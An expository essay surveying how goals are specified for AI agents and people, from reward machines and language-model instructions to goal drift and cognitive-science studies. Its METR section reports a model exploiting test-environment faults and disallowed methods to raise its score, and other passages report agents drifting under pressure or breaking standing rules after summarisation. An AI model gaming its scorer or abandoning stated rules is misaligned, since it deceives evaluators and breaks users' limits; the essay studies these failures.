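Language models have since done part of the translation. Li and colleagues gave two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, an English description of each grid task and a list of the propositions, and asked for a reward machine. Both models were right in all five attempts on three of the tasks. On the fourth, visiting all six objects in order of colour, o3 was right every time and GPT-4o never was, although it got only one transition wrong in each attempt. The researchers' own machine for that task has 10 states and 18 transitions. Neither model needed to see the grid, because the classifier separately linked the word "red" to red things. But the descriptions were much more careful than a volunteer's account of a game. They specified when the run should end and what should happen after a mistake, so the models had little to interpret.

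Eureka, a system from 2023, has a language model write reward functions as ordinary code and revise them based on how well the trained agent performs. Memery and Subr (2026), in *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces*, object that the resulting code is hard to interpret and doesn't break down into meaningful parts. Their system, which works on physics puzzles and simulated billiards, tries to extend the vocabulary automatically. A person or a language model supplies labels such as "ball rolls over obstacle". For each label, a language model proposes short programs that might detect the pattern in a simulator's raw output, and an evolutionary search improves them. A language model can then turn a goal in plain English into a reward program that uses these detectors, and a standard optimiser looks for actions that score well. Memery and Subr's programs therefore guide behaviour,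 which Davidson and colleagues' programs have not yet done.

This makes the vocabulary easier to extend, but the vocabulary still depends on one setting because the system has to learn a separate library for each environment. The grounding problem also returns in a new form. The search scores detectors higher if they give similar output when objects move in similar ways, add something to the existing library, and are short and fast. The score doesn't measure whether a detector labelled "bounce" responds to bounces. That depends on how well the language model interpreted the label and on later tuning of the library.

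## The view that a goal is a description in ordinary language

If a language model can turn an English description into a reward machine, it may be able to act on the English directly. On this view, the sentence is the goal. A user types "bring coffee to the office without stepping on the plants", and the agent works from those words without first converting them into a target state or program.

People already state goals in ordinary language. Arumugam, Karamcheti and colleagues (2017), in *Grounding Natural Language Instructions to Semantic Goal Representations for Abstraction and Generalization*, describe an expert forklift operator training a novice. Within thirty seconds the operator says "Grab a pallet", "Make sure your forks are centered" and "Tilt back a little bit". These commands are at three levels of detail, and the trainee needs no special notation for any of them. Sentences can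 also express goals that are hard to write in other forms. Davidson and colleagues knew of no obvious program for "I want to do well in school", but a pupil can say it and a tutor can start work on it without anyone first drawing up a list of propositions.

Most current agents also work this way. Language-model agents usually receive their goals as written instructions, so Arike, Donoway and colleagues chose to study goals of this kind in their *Technical Report* (2025) on goal drift.

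### Earlier systems that took instructions

SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd described in 1971, used handwritten grammar rules to turn typed commands into simple programs. Later systems learned from examples. Some turned a command into a fixed sequence of robot actions, which is unreliable if the surroundings change. In 2015, MacGlashan and colleagues instead translated commands into reward functions and used a planner to find the actions.

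Arumugam and colleagues built on this with a system that turned "Take the block to blue room" into a condition with a placeholder, `blockInRoom block0 roomIsBlue`. A separate module worked out which room was blue. The system also estimated how detailed each command was and planned at that level of detail, which made it several orders of magnitude faster than ordinary planners in large environments. But the robot's goal was still a reward function, and the command only determined which one.

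In IMAGINE, which Colas and colleagues presented in 2020, the agent's goals were sentences. A simulated partner described what the agent had just done, and the agent learned to recognise when such a description was true. It then made up new goals by swapping words between sentences it knew, and practised those as well.

### How a sentence steers an agent

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a vector. From all the tokens so far it computes a probability for the next one. In an agent, some of the text that the model produces is a command to a tool, such as a search engine or a robot's motors. The result comes back as more text, and the model continues from there. The policy is therefore

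$$\pi(a_t \mid x_1, x_2, \dots, x_n)$$

where a_t is the next action and the x's are all the tokens in the model's context, meaning the text it can currently read. A goal-conditioned policy π(a | s, g) has a separate input for the goal. Here the goal is a few of the x's, along with descriptions of tools, earlier actions, their results and any messages that have arrived. Developers usually put it in the system prompt, an opening block of instructions that they train the model to treat as more important than later text.

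The goal competes with the rest of the context through attention, the operation by which a model decides how much each token contributes. Each token i gets a relevance score s_i, and its weight is

$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Attention weights add up to 1, so a goal's share can shrink as the context grows. Suppose the goal takes 30 tokens and each has 100 times the weight of an ordinary token. In a context of 3,000 tokens, the goal gets about half the weight. In a context of 30,000, it gets about 9%. A real model has many layers of attention and can learn to compensate, so the goal won't necessarily lose influence in a long context, but nothing in the architecture guarantees it a share of the weight.

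In Colas and colleagues' pair (z_g, R_g), a sentence supplies the code for the goal but not the function that measures success. A person, a test program or another language model has to measure it. A person is slow, and a program checks only what its author thought of. A model can apply the sentence directly, but it makes mistakes. In *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025), Yang, Shi and colleagues checked a sample of their model judges' verdicts by hand and found that the judges agreed with people 95.6% of the time on average. At that rate, a judge checking twenty requirements would disagree with a person on nearly one of them per answer. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a common error in which an agent verifying another's work is too strict and rejects results that already meet the goal.

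### What the coffee sentence leaves open

"Bring coffee to the office without stepping on the plants" is clearer than most requests, but it doesn't settle any of the following:

- whether a cold or half-full cup counts
- whether the cup should go on the desk or just inside the door
- how soon it should arrive
- whether the robot may knock a plant over, as long as it doesn't step on it
- whether it may move the plants if they block every route
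- whether to bring tea, or come back and report, if the machine is broken
- whether one cup completes the errand, or somebody wants coffee every morning

A human colleague would guess most of these correctly. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) points out that linguists regard such gaps as a normal feature of human language. Yang and colleagues measured how well language models guess. They collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks (explaining code, advising travellers and describing products) and left half of each task's requirements out of each prompt. In 41.1% of cases, the model still met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. That share was highest for format requirements, at 70.7%, and much lower for requirements that apply only in certain conditions, at 22.9%. The question "What if the machine is broken?" concerns a requirement of this second kind.

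The guesses also change when the developer updates the model. When the prompt didn't ask for text that readers could skim, one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o was 48% less likely to produce it than the previous version. The reasoning model in the study, o3-mini, guessed more requirements than the weakest model. All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones probably guess even more, but a user can't tell from the sentence which gaps a given model will fill.

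### Whether the goal lasts

Goal drift is an agent's tendency to depart from its original goal over time. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, distinguishes it from a loss of accuracy. A coffee-serving robot has drifted if it starts watering the plants instead, whereas it is getting less accurate if it spills more coffee as the day goes on.

Arike and colleagues tested for drift in a simulated investment firm. The system prompt told a language model to manage a portfolio either for maximum profit or for minimum carbon emissions, and no stock served both goals. The model then received emails and news articles that favoured the other goal but never directly ordered it to switch. The drift score compares φ_b, the share of the budget that the model put into the right stocks without such pressure, with φ_e, the share under pressure:

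$$GD = \max(0,\; \varphi_b - \varphi_e)$$

A model that goes from 80% to 60% scores 0.2. Arike and colleagues ran each test with 20 random seeds on four models from 2024. When the prompt only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for emissions. The drift nearly disappeared when the prompt added that this was the model's "one and only goal" and that it should completely ignore the other consideration.

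Some of this may not have been drift. Under the short prompt, a manager who reads worrying letters about pollution and buys cleaner stocks might be interpreting "maximise profits" as most employers would want. The messages worked best when they appealed to being helpful, harmless or honest, which developers train models to be. Some of the score therefore reflects ambiguity in the short prompt.

A harder test avoids part of this problem. The model's instructions were to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size, then cut emissions for the rest of the run. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, never bought the wrong stocks after the switch, even after more than 90,000 tokens of profit-seeking. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, drifted substantially after only 16 rounds. Models were generally worse at selling their old stocks than at buying the right new ones.

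To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking phase with meaningless text of the same length. Most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the prompt was not the main cause. They then kept the incoming messages but replaced the model's own replies with nonsense, and drift grew with the number of nonsense replies. This suggests that models copy the pattern of behaviour in their context, though most of the correlations supporting this were not statistically significant.

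Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the investment test on newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under pressure alone, every model except GPT-4o mini, kept for comparison, showed essentially no drift over 30 rounds. The researchers then had each model take over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Several continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the stated goal. This is what one would expect if models copy patterns. However, in a second simulation, where the models decided the order of patients in an emergency room, most recovered well.

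Some of the apparent drift again came from the prompt's wording. GPT-5-mini handled the takeover imperfectly until the prompt stated that the whole budget included stocks the fund already held. After that it followed the goal consistently.

### The plants are the part most at risk

The coffee goal combines a requirement with a prohibition, and models seem to stop following prohibitions sooner. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, gave models eight formatting rules during a simulated debugging session. Three required something, such as including an incident number in every reply, and five prohibited something, such as using bullet points. With extra tool descriptions in the context, Mistral Large 3 obeyed the ban on bullet points in 73% of runs at turn 5 but only 33% at turn 16, while it included the incident number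 every time. Three of the four models with detailed data showed this difference, and the fourth, Gemma 4 31B, hardly ever broke a rule.

Gamage's explanation is that accumulating text dilutes attention to the rules. But when neutral padding of similar length replaced the tool descriptions, most or all of the effect disappeared in the two models tested. That fits better with Arike and colleagues' finding that the content of a long context matters more than its length. Copying could also explain the difference between rules, since a reply with an incident number sets an example for the next reply, and so does a reply with a stray bullet point. The study covers only formatting, and its results may not apply to a rule against stepping on plants, because models tend strongly to use bullet points while robots have no particular tendency to step on plants.

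A prohibition can also disappear from the context. When an agent's history grows too long, the software around it usually replaces older text with a summary. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave seven models standing rules, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, and later asked the models to break them. No model did so while the rules were visible. After one round of summarising, the models broke them in 30% of runs. Chen examined 81 of the summarised runs more closely. The rule survived the summary in 18 of them, and the model obeyed it every time. The summary omitted the rule in the other 63, and the model broke it in 40% of those.

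For the coffee robot, "has coffee, two corridors from the office" would summarize progress well but omit the plants. The model that writes the summary affects whether rules are broken more than the model that acts on it. GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7% of runs with its own summaries and in 53% with summaries by a DeepSeek model. Chen deliberately used short summaries, and longer ones preserved more rules. Copying the rule back into the context after each summary eliminated violations and used about 47 tokens.

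*The Horizon Gap* cites Vending-Bench, a 2025 test in which models run a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens. Every model had some runs that collapsed, and these rarely recovered, but the collapses had no clear link to the context window filling up.

### When the user changes the goal

A user can easily revise a goal written as a sentence by typing another one. The agent must then work out which parts of the old goal still apply. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) studied three kinds of change. In the errand example, the user might add a detail ("make it decaf"), correct one ("the third floor, not the second") or move to a related task ("now collect the empty cups from there").

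They took existing test questions with known answers and generated earlier turns before each one, with two changes of each kind. Every conversation ended on the original question, so the original scoring still worked. The table gives the model's accuracy in per cent when it got the whole question at once, then after the six changes.

| Task | GPT 5.1 | GPT 5.2 | GPT 5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
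| School mathematics | 98 → 82 | 99 → 83 | 99 → 80.5 | 98 → 82 |
| Database queries | 72 → 66 | 77 → 61 | 80 → 71 | 75 → 72 |
| Web research | 49 → 34 | 53 → 50 | 65 → 57 | 51 → 40 |
| Software repair | 72 → 0 | 80 → 62 | 86 → 80 | 86 → 84 |

Tack and colleagues attribute GPT 5.1's score of zero to the model using up its allowance of tool calls, so the score doesn't mean that it lost track of every goal. In mathematics, scores fell most when the user switched tasks. GPT 5.5 scored 87.5% in that case, compared with 96% when the user only added details and 97% when the user only made corrections.

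A further test separated losing track of the goal from failing to act on it by restating the full current request at every turn. On database queries with task switches, this raised GPT 5.5's score from 65% to 75%, compared with 80% when the question was asked on its own. So about two-thirds of the loss came from failing to work out what the user now wanted. The rest remained even when the goal was restated, perhaps because the older text still distracted the model. Some of the difficulty may also come from the artificial conversations, since each new turn contained only what had changed, and a person might have repeated more.

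### When the scorer and the sentence disagree

Even when an agent keeps its goal, someone or something must decide whether it succeeded. In a June report by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, the result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended almost entirely on how success was judged. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is the time a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time, not how long the model can run.

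In some of METR's software tasks, the model improved its score by exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task disallowed. METR calls this cheating, and detected it more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. The estimate of the time horizon changed with the way METR counted these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
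|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. The model's behaviour is the same in every row, yet the highest estimate is more than 23 times the lowest. If the goal is whatever the scorer rewards, as the reward view implies, the cheating attempts are successes. If the goal is the task description as its author meant it, they are failures. METR's standard method takes the description's side, but applying it requires someone to detect the cheating and decide what the author meant. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so part of the gap may come from the sentences. (Whether such a model has a different goal of its own is a separate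 question.)

### Repairs

Defenders of language goals can reply that these are faults of particular models and careless prompts. The drift results partly support this reply, since models from 2024 drifted from their goals after a few emails and those from 2025 mostly didn't. But progress has been uneven. In Tack and colleagues' mathematics conversations, three successive OpenAI models scored 82%, 83% and 80.5%, although they improved considerably at research and software repair. METR's finding is a bigger problem for this reply, because a more capable model may also be better at finding the differences between a description and its scorer.

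Another remedy is to have the agent ask for clarification. In *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration*, Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) recommend asking when plausible readings of a request would lead to substantially different actions. The coffee robot would ask about moving the plants but not about where on the desk to put the cup. They cite CollabLLM, a 2025 training method that rewards a model for how a whole simulated conversation turns out and not just for its next reply. Models trained this way ask more about unclear requests and do better at the tasks. This is encouraging, though a simulated user may answer questions more patiently than a busy person would. Molinaro and colleagues also cite work in which users review an agent's plan before it starts.

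The user can also state the criteria for success. This helped in the investment simulations, where a sentence or two removed much of the drift, but stating criteria works less well as the list grows. Yang and colleagues put up to 19 requirements in a prompt and found that accuracy on the stated ones fell by as much as 19%, with the largest drop in the smaller model. A method that left out requirements the model already met did better than standard ways of improving prompts and used 43% fewer tokens. Newer models may well handle longer lists. But if the criteria become precise enough for a program to check, the designer is close to writing the goal as a program again, with a fixed vocabulary and a scorer that can miss something.

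Questions and criteria both depend on users knowing what they want. Molinaro and colleagues cite experiments from 2008 in which people listing their objectives for a decision often left out ones they later recognised as important. For example, a user may realise that they wanted the robot to wait outside only when it brings the first cup in the middle of a phone call.

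## The view from cognitive science that goals shape states, actions and rewards

The coffee robot's state has a flag for coffee because a designer knew the errand and chose what the state would record. People have no designer and must work out for themselves what to notice. A theory of human goals therefore can't start from a finished description of the world, although the four views above mostly do.

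In *A goal-centric outlook on learning*, Molinaro and Collins (2023) argue that the goal comes first and shapes what counts as a state, an action and a reward. Their example is two skiers on the same slope, one trying to win a slalom race and the other trying to find friends. The racer considers turns that pass the gates in the correct direction and finds a fast finish rewarding. The other skier, for whom the gates are at most something to avoid, looks for a short way to the friends and finds reaching them rewarding.

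Molinaro and Collins change the textbook definitions of reinforcement learning to fit this view. In the textbook version, the environment defines the reward. Molinaro and Collins instead define reward as a signal that measures the agent's performance on its current goal. They define a state as the agent's representation of the environment, and a goal as a representation of a future state that the agent "is motivated to realize". This motivation is close to the commitment that Colas and colleagues left out of their pair (z_g, R_g).

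### One chair, two goals

In *How usefulness shapes neural representations during goal-directed behavior*, Castegnetti, Zurita and De Martino (2021) asked 30 volunteers to imagine they had crash-landed a cargo plane on a desert island. The volunteers could escape by lighting a fire for rescuers to see or by keeping a boat anchored until morning. On the first day, they rated how useful each of 120 items from the wreck would be for each goal. The two sets of ratings shared only about 1.4% of their variance, so an item's usefulness for one goal barely predicted its usefulness for the other.

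On the second day, the volunteers lay in a brain scanner while the goal switched back and forth. In most trials they imagined using a single item for the current goal, and in the rest they chose the better of two items. The ratings for the current goal predicted their choices, but the ratings for the other goal and the items' monetary value did not.

The researchers also compared the patterns of brain activity that different items produced. They measured the difference between two patterns as 1 minus their correlation, and tested whether these differences matched the differences in usefulness. Suppose a volunteer gave these ratings out of 10 (the numbers are illustrative):

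| Item | Lighting a fire | Anchoring a boat |
|---|---|---|
| Wooden chair | 9 | 1 |
| Metal chair | 1 | 5 |
| Safe | 1 | 9 |

In a region that represents usefulness, the two chairs should produce very different patterns when the goal is to make a fire, while the metal chair and the safe should produce similar ones. When the goal is to anchor the boat, the metal chair's pattern should be about halfway between those of the other chair and the safe. Castegnetti and colleagues found this arrangement in several parts of the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, even in trials where the volunteers only imagined using an item. No region's patterns matched the items' usefulness for the other goal.

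However, in a large region that included the primary visual areas, an item produced similar patterns under both goals. The volunteers' brains therefore kept a description of the chair that didn't depend on the goal, and added one that did. This supports the claim that goals shape states, but not the stronger claim that no states exist before there is a goal. Keeping a description that doesn't depend on the goal also seems sensible, because somebody who switches between the fire and the boat needs to recognise the same chair each time.

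### Sticking to the chosen target

Goals also affect which actions people consider. Molinaro and Collins describe experiments in which children fetched things from a room efficiently when simply asked to, but added extra steps, such as following patterns on the floor, when asked to do it as a game. The extra steps make sense if the goal includes playing as well as fetching.

A goal can also narrow the choice of actions. *Intention beyond desire* (Cheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) studied how people deal with conflicting desires by asking players to reach either of two equally distant targets on a grid as fast as possible. Players sometimes drifted off course, supposedly at random, but the experimenters had designed one of these drifts to bring them closer to the target they had not chosen. For example, a player two steps from the chosen target and four from the other might end up three steps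 from the first and one from the second. Switching would then save two steps, but players typically stuck to their original target.

If the only goal is to reach either target quickly, the best policy depends only on the player's position. Two players on the same square should make the same move, whichever target each had in mind before. The result suggests that players added a goal of their own and acted on something more like the goal-conditioned policy π(a | s, g), where g is the chosen target. Persistence alone doesn't prove this, since habits persist too. To distinguish goal-directed behaviour from habit in animals, researchers make the outcome worthless and see whether the behaviour stops.

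Researchers explain this persistence in several ways. Molinaro and Collins suggest that switching goals takes effort because the brain has to reconfigure how it processes information. *Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain* (2014) proposes that people weigh benefits and drawbacks carefully while choosing a goal, but that progress towards it dominates once they are pursuing it. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, in *Intentional commitment as a spontaneous presentation of self*, suggest that people keep commitments to themselves as if somebody were watching. If so, persistence should vary with the social setting, whereas persistence caused only by the effort of switching should be much the same when nobody is there.

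An earlier conference paper, *Intention beyond Desire*, reported resistance to disruption only in humans, along with other signs of commitment such as avoiding paths that would tempt them to change plans. But some language models also persisted in a task from *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), where participants could abandon their current goal for a better offer. The average bias towards staying was 3.17 for people, 2.49 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.55 for GPT-5, where higher numbers mean more persistence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched once in each of 10 runs out of 40, and never in the rest, which was too few switches to calculate a bias. People completed 38.6 goals on average and GPT-5 completed 36.7, so its extra persistence may have led it to complete slightly fewer goals. These models may persist for a different reason than people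 do, since language models tend to copy the pattern of behaviour already in their context.

### Learning from an image called "goal"

A coffee robot's designer decides in advance which outcomes are rewarding, whereas people can decide this as they act. *Executive Function Assigns Value to Novel Goal-Congruent Outcomes* (McDougle, Ballard and colleagues, 2021) found that people could learn from abstract images they had never seen, once they knew which image meant success. The images also produced activity in the brain's reward circuits.

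Molinaro and Collins (2026) studied the drawbacks of this flexibility in *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning*. In each block of their task, participants learned by trial and error which of three keys went with each of six pictures, each shown 12 times. In some blocks, the correct key earned "+1" and a wrong key "+0". In the others, each trial began with two abstract images, one labelled "Goal" and the other "Nongoal", and the correct key always produced the goal image. Participants then pressed another key to "collect" a good outcome, which showed whether and how quickly they recognised it as good.

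In the first experiment, with 54 participants after exclusions, people learned better from points than from goal images, although both kinds of feedback contain the same information about which key is correct. The difference in accuracy was between 3 and 10 percentage points (95% interval) even when the same goal image applied throughout the block. If people simply converted a goal image into a reward of 1, they should have learned equally well from both. Accuracy fell further as the number of pairs of goal and nongoal images in a block rose from one to four. This is surprising because each trial displayed the only pair that mattered in that trial, so participants never needed to remember the others. They also recognised goal images about as well as points.

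Molinaro and Collins explain the results with working memory, the small store that holds whatever a person is currently thinking about. At first, the learner holds the goal image in working memory and compares it with the outcome, which leaves less room for learning about the keys. If the goals have enough in common, the learner can replace them with a short rule such as "all goal images are purple", a step called reward function compression. With practice, the rule moves into long-term memory, and the learner can apply it without using up working memory.

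### Four good figures out of eight

Their second experiment tested whether a simple rule helps. The outcomes were now eight figures that varied in fill (full or empty), colour and shape. In every goal block, four figures were goals and four were not. In "compressible" blocks, one feature, such as fill, was enough to identify a goal. In "incompressible" blocks, participants needed all three features. In one such block, the goals were a full orange diamond, a full green circle, an empty green diamond and an empty orange circle.

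Let f be 1 for a full figure, c be 1 for an orange one and d be 1 for a diamond, and let each be 0 otherwise. The reward functions for these two examples are

$$r_{\text{compressible}} = f \qquad\qquad r_{\text{incompressible}} = (f + c + d) \bmod 2$$

In words, an incompressible goal has an odd number of the three features. Any two features are useless for identifying a goal without the third, because half the figures that match on those two are goals. A computer could easily store either formula, but people rarely notice the odd-number rule unaided, so participants probably had to memorise four figures. A short formula therefore doesn't guarantee that a person can compress the goal, which is what matters here.

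The 51 participants in the analysis learned the correct keys better in compressible blocks, by 3 to 13 percentage points (95% interval). Repetition can't explain this, because both kinds of block had the same number of figures and showed them equally often. The advantage also doesn't seem to come only from participants failing to recognise goals in incompressible blocks. They made more mistakes when collecting outcomes in those blocks, but the advantage remained after Molinaro and Collins controlled for those mistakes, and people with a larger gap in recognition did not have a significantly larger gap in learning.

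When the same goal figures returned later in the experiment, average accuracy rose from 53% to 66%, and the time to collect an outcome fell from 422 to 316 milliseconds. Both improvements were larger in compressible blocks.

The computational model starts from a standard learning rule. After each answer, the learner updates an estimate Q of how good that key is for that picture:

$$Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha\,(r - Q)$$

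Here r is 1 for a good outcome and 0 for a bad one, and α is the learning rate. If Q starts at 0 and α is 0.3, three correct answers raise Q to 1 − 0.7³, or about 0.66. If α is 0.15, the same three answers raise it to only about 0.39. The full model also includes forgetting and habits.

Among models that let one parameter differ between block types, those that varied α fitted best, so goal images seem to slow learning rather than make choices more erratic. Molinaro and Collins then calculated α from the time each participant took to collect outcomes in each block type. This model had fewer free parameters and fitted about as well in the first experiment and better in the second. A model based on the time taken to choose a key fitted worse in both experiments.

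Four more experiments, two of them reanalyses of older data, tested other explanations. When the goal images stayed the same across blocks, people eventually learned from them almost as well as from points. Showing the images more often didn't help when there were too many to hold in mind. Learning suffered when an image was the goal on one trial and the nongoal on another, even though the images were always labeled. This inconsistency shouldn't have mattered if people assigned value afresh each time without difficulty.

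The evidence for compression itself is still indirect. The model uses reaction time as a stand-in for compression and doesn't describe how people form the rule. Molinaro and Collins point out that the causation could run the other way, since someone who knows the correct key expects a good outcome and can collect it faster. The participants were also all students at one university, and their goals were very simple.

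Even so, the results qualify the reward view as an account of people. Learners have a reward function, but they have to build it from the goal, and the goal's structure affects how easily they can do so. A compressed rule may also leave out something important. If a coffee robot stored its goal as "brown liquid in a cup", it could check for success quickly but would also reward itself for tea. Molinaro and Collins leave it to future work to test whether people make this kind of error.

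### Grouping experiences by the goal

*States as goal-directed concepts* (Amir, Niv and Langdon, 2024) turns the claim that goals shape states into a formal definition, and *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) develops it further. The idea comes from Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher of around the seventh century, who held that people group things under one concept because they serve the same purpose. For example, a thirsty person counts anything they can drink from as a cup.

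An experience is a sequence of observations and actions, h = (o₁, a₁, …, oₙ, aₙ). Because the world and the agent may both behave randomly, a policy gives a probability distribution over experiences. As in Bowling and colleagues' axioms, a goal g is a preference between such distributions. A ⪰_g B means that A is at least as good as B under g. If B ⪰_g A as well, the two are equivalent, written A ∼_g B. A telic state, from the Greek word for an end or purpose, is a set of distributions that are all equivalent to one another:

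$$S_g = \Delta(H)\,/\sim_g$$

Here Δ(H) is the set of all distributions over finite experiences, and S_g is the result of dividing it into telic states.

For example, suppose a coffee robot can choose among four policies, and its goal is to make some event as likely as possible. The table gives the probability of three such events under each policy.

| Policy | Robot in office | Coffee in office | Coffee in office, plants intact |
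|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the office | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fetch coffee and cut across a plant | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Fetch coffee and go round the plant | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fetch coffee, then toss a coin between the two routes | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

If the goal is only to be in the office, all four policies belong to one telic state, and the robot can ignore the differences between them. If the goal is coffee in the office, there are two telic states, because arriving without coffee now differs from arriving with it. If the plants matter too, there are three. The robot that brings no coffee now shares a telic state with the one that crushes a plant, since both fail completely, though their runs look nothing alike. Amir and colleagues give a similar example of a walker who doesn't care which route they take to the park until they want a coffee on the way.

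A telic state doesn't necessarily contain everything the robot needs to act. Suppose the goal ranks experiences only by whether coffee has been delivered. Before any delivery, a robot carrying coffee and a robot without it have had equally good experiences, so they are in the same telic state, even though the first should head for the office and the second for the coffee machine. A reward machine distinguishes these cases because its internal states record what remains to be done. To distinguish them with telic states, the designer would have to refine the goal, for instance by ranking "has coffee" between "has nothing" and "has delivered".

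### Small steps need fine distinctions

If every difference in probability counted, there would be infinitely many telic states, one for each probability of success. *Learning telic-controllable state representations* (Amir, Langdon and Tiomkin, 2024) therefore assumes that an agent can't detect differences smaller than some tolerance ε. But this tolerance alone doesn't sort policies into separate groups. With ε at 0.1, success rates of 50% and 58% count as the same, and so do 58% and 66%, but 50% and 66% do not. Fixed boundaries between groups avoid this problem, and the paper's worked example uses them.

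Where the boundaries lie affects how hard it is to get from one telic state to another. Suppose the robot always fetches coffee and then goes round the plant with probability p. It currently tosses a coin, so p is 0.5. The complexity of changing p to q is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. In bits, it is

$$D(q \,\|\, p) = q \log_2 \frac{q}{p} + (1 - q) \log_2 \frac{1 - q}{1 - p}$$

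Suppose there are two telic states, "spares the plants at least 95% of the time" and "spares them less often". Raising the robot's probability of sparing the plants from 0.5 to 0.95 takes about 0.71 bits. If the robot can manage only 0.4 bits in one update, the better state is out of reach. Splitting the lower state at 85% allows the robot to get there in two steps that are both within the limit, since moving from 0.5 to 0.85 takes 0.39 bits and moving from 0.85 to 0.95 takes another 0.07.

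Amir and colleagues call a representation telic-controllable if the agent can reach every telic state through a finite number of such limited updates. When a state is too far away, their algorithm inserts an intermediate one and ranks it between the agent's present state and the distant one. A coarse representation gives the agent few states to track, but moving between them may require a large change of policy. A finer one allows smaller changes, but the agent must detect smaller differences. For example, if a policy succeeds 80% of the time, its measured success rate over 100 runs typically varies by about 4 percentage points either way, so it is hard to tell from a policy that succeeds 85% of the time.

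Inserting a state also changes the goal, because the agent now prefers some policies to others that it used to regard as equally good. The runner's aim of beating yesterday's time has a similar effect. Amir and colleagues illustrate the algorithm only with a simulated walker on a line, so it is unclear how well the algorithm would work for an agent with many possible behaviours.

### Planning with parts of the map left out

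There is better evidence that people trade detail for simplicity when they plan. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, call a simplified model of a task a construal. In their mazes, a construal is the set of obstacles that a person takes into account. Its value is

$$\text{VOR}(c) = U(\pi_c) - |c|$$

Here π_c is the best plan for a maze containing only the obstacles in c, U(π_c) is how well that plan works in the real maze, and |c| is the number of obstacles in c. For example, suppose each step lowers U by 1, obstacle A blocks the direct route, and obstacle B is in a far corner. Somebody who ignores both obstacles walks into A and takes 14 steps, for a value of −14. Somebody who considers only A takes 11 steps, for a value of −11 − 1 = −12. Considering B as well lowers the value to −13 without shortening the route. The best construal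 therefore includes only A.

In the first experiment, 161 people each solved twelve mazes with seven obstacles. After each maze, they rated how aware they had been of every obstacle. People were generally more aware of the obstacles that, according to the model, they should include. The same was true when the obstacles disappeared before people started moving, which forced them to plan the whole route in advance.

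To test whether people simply notice whatever is near their path, Ho and colleagues designed mazes in which some obstacles were far from the best route but important for choosing it. Participants then had to say which of two obstacles had been in the maze. The construal model predicted both their accuracy and their confidence. When the researchers combined it with ten other predictors, including visual cues and standard search methods, removing the construal model worsened the fit more than removing any other predictor.

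These experiments support the idea that people fit their model of the world to the task, but they don't isolate the effect of the goal. The obstacles, starting point and goal all changed between mazes, so nobody compared the same maze under two goals. The construals also simplify only what happens when a person moves, and keep the original states, actions and utilities. How people find a good construal is also an open question. Seven obstacles allow 128 possible construals, and checking them all would take far more work than planning with the full map.

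*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) uses the same theory in reverse, to infer from behaviour what a person was paying attention to. In its driving example, someone who considers only the car they are passing may plan a manoeuvre that ends in a crash with another car. An observer who assumed the driver had seen everything might wrongly conclude that the driver didn't mind crashing.

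### Can a larger reward problem do the same?

Someone who thinks that goals are rewards can accept all these findings and still deny that the findings require a new theory. If the state includes the current goal and any memory the goal requires, a single reward function can cover every case. A wooden chair has one value when the goal is a fire and another when the goal is an anchor. In the key-learning task, the reward is 1 if the outcome matches the goal image. The player who walked two extra steps to her original target was acting optimally if changing targets carries a penalty equal to three steps. Ho and colleagues' formula is already a utility minus a cost.

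The telic framework can be treated the same way. When Amir and colleagues applied it to rats choosing between two drinking wells, they described each rat's goal as a weighted sum of large versus small drinks, short versus long delays, and right-hand versus left-hand choices. They divided this sum by the length of the experience, which makes it close to an average reward.

Molinaro and Collins also use value to explain where goals come from. They treat choosing a goal as a decision based on value, although in their account an outcome's value depends on the goal. They acknowledge this circularity and suggest that it may help explain habits and addiction.

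Amir and colleagues reply that even if a complicated enough reward function could express any goal, it might not explain why anyone pursues that goal. They give the example of musicians, who enjoy how their actions and the sounds fit together, and argue that a single number may miss what makes this desirable. This is a fair criticism of reward as an explanation, but they don't identify any behaviour that a reward model would get wrong.

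Their other reply is that a Markov reward works only if somebody who knows the goal has put the relevant history into the state. Suppose a rat must visit several places in order, with a time limit for each stage, before it gets any food. As with the coffee flag, somebody must add the visits and times to the state. Amir and colleagues predict that agents using telic states would learn such tasks faster, but they haven't tested this. This also isn't an argument for telic states in particular, because a reward machine can derive the necessary memory from a formula.

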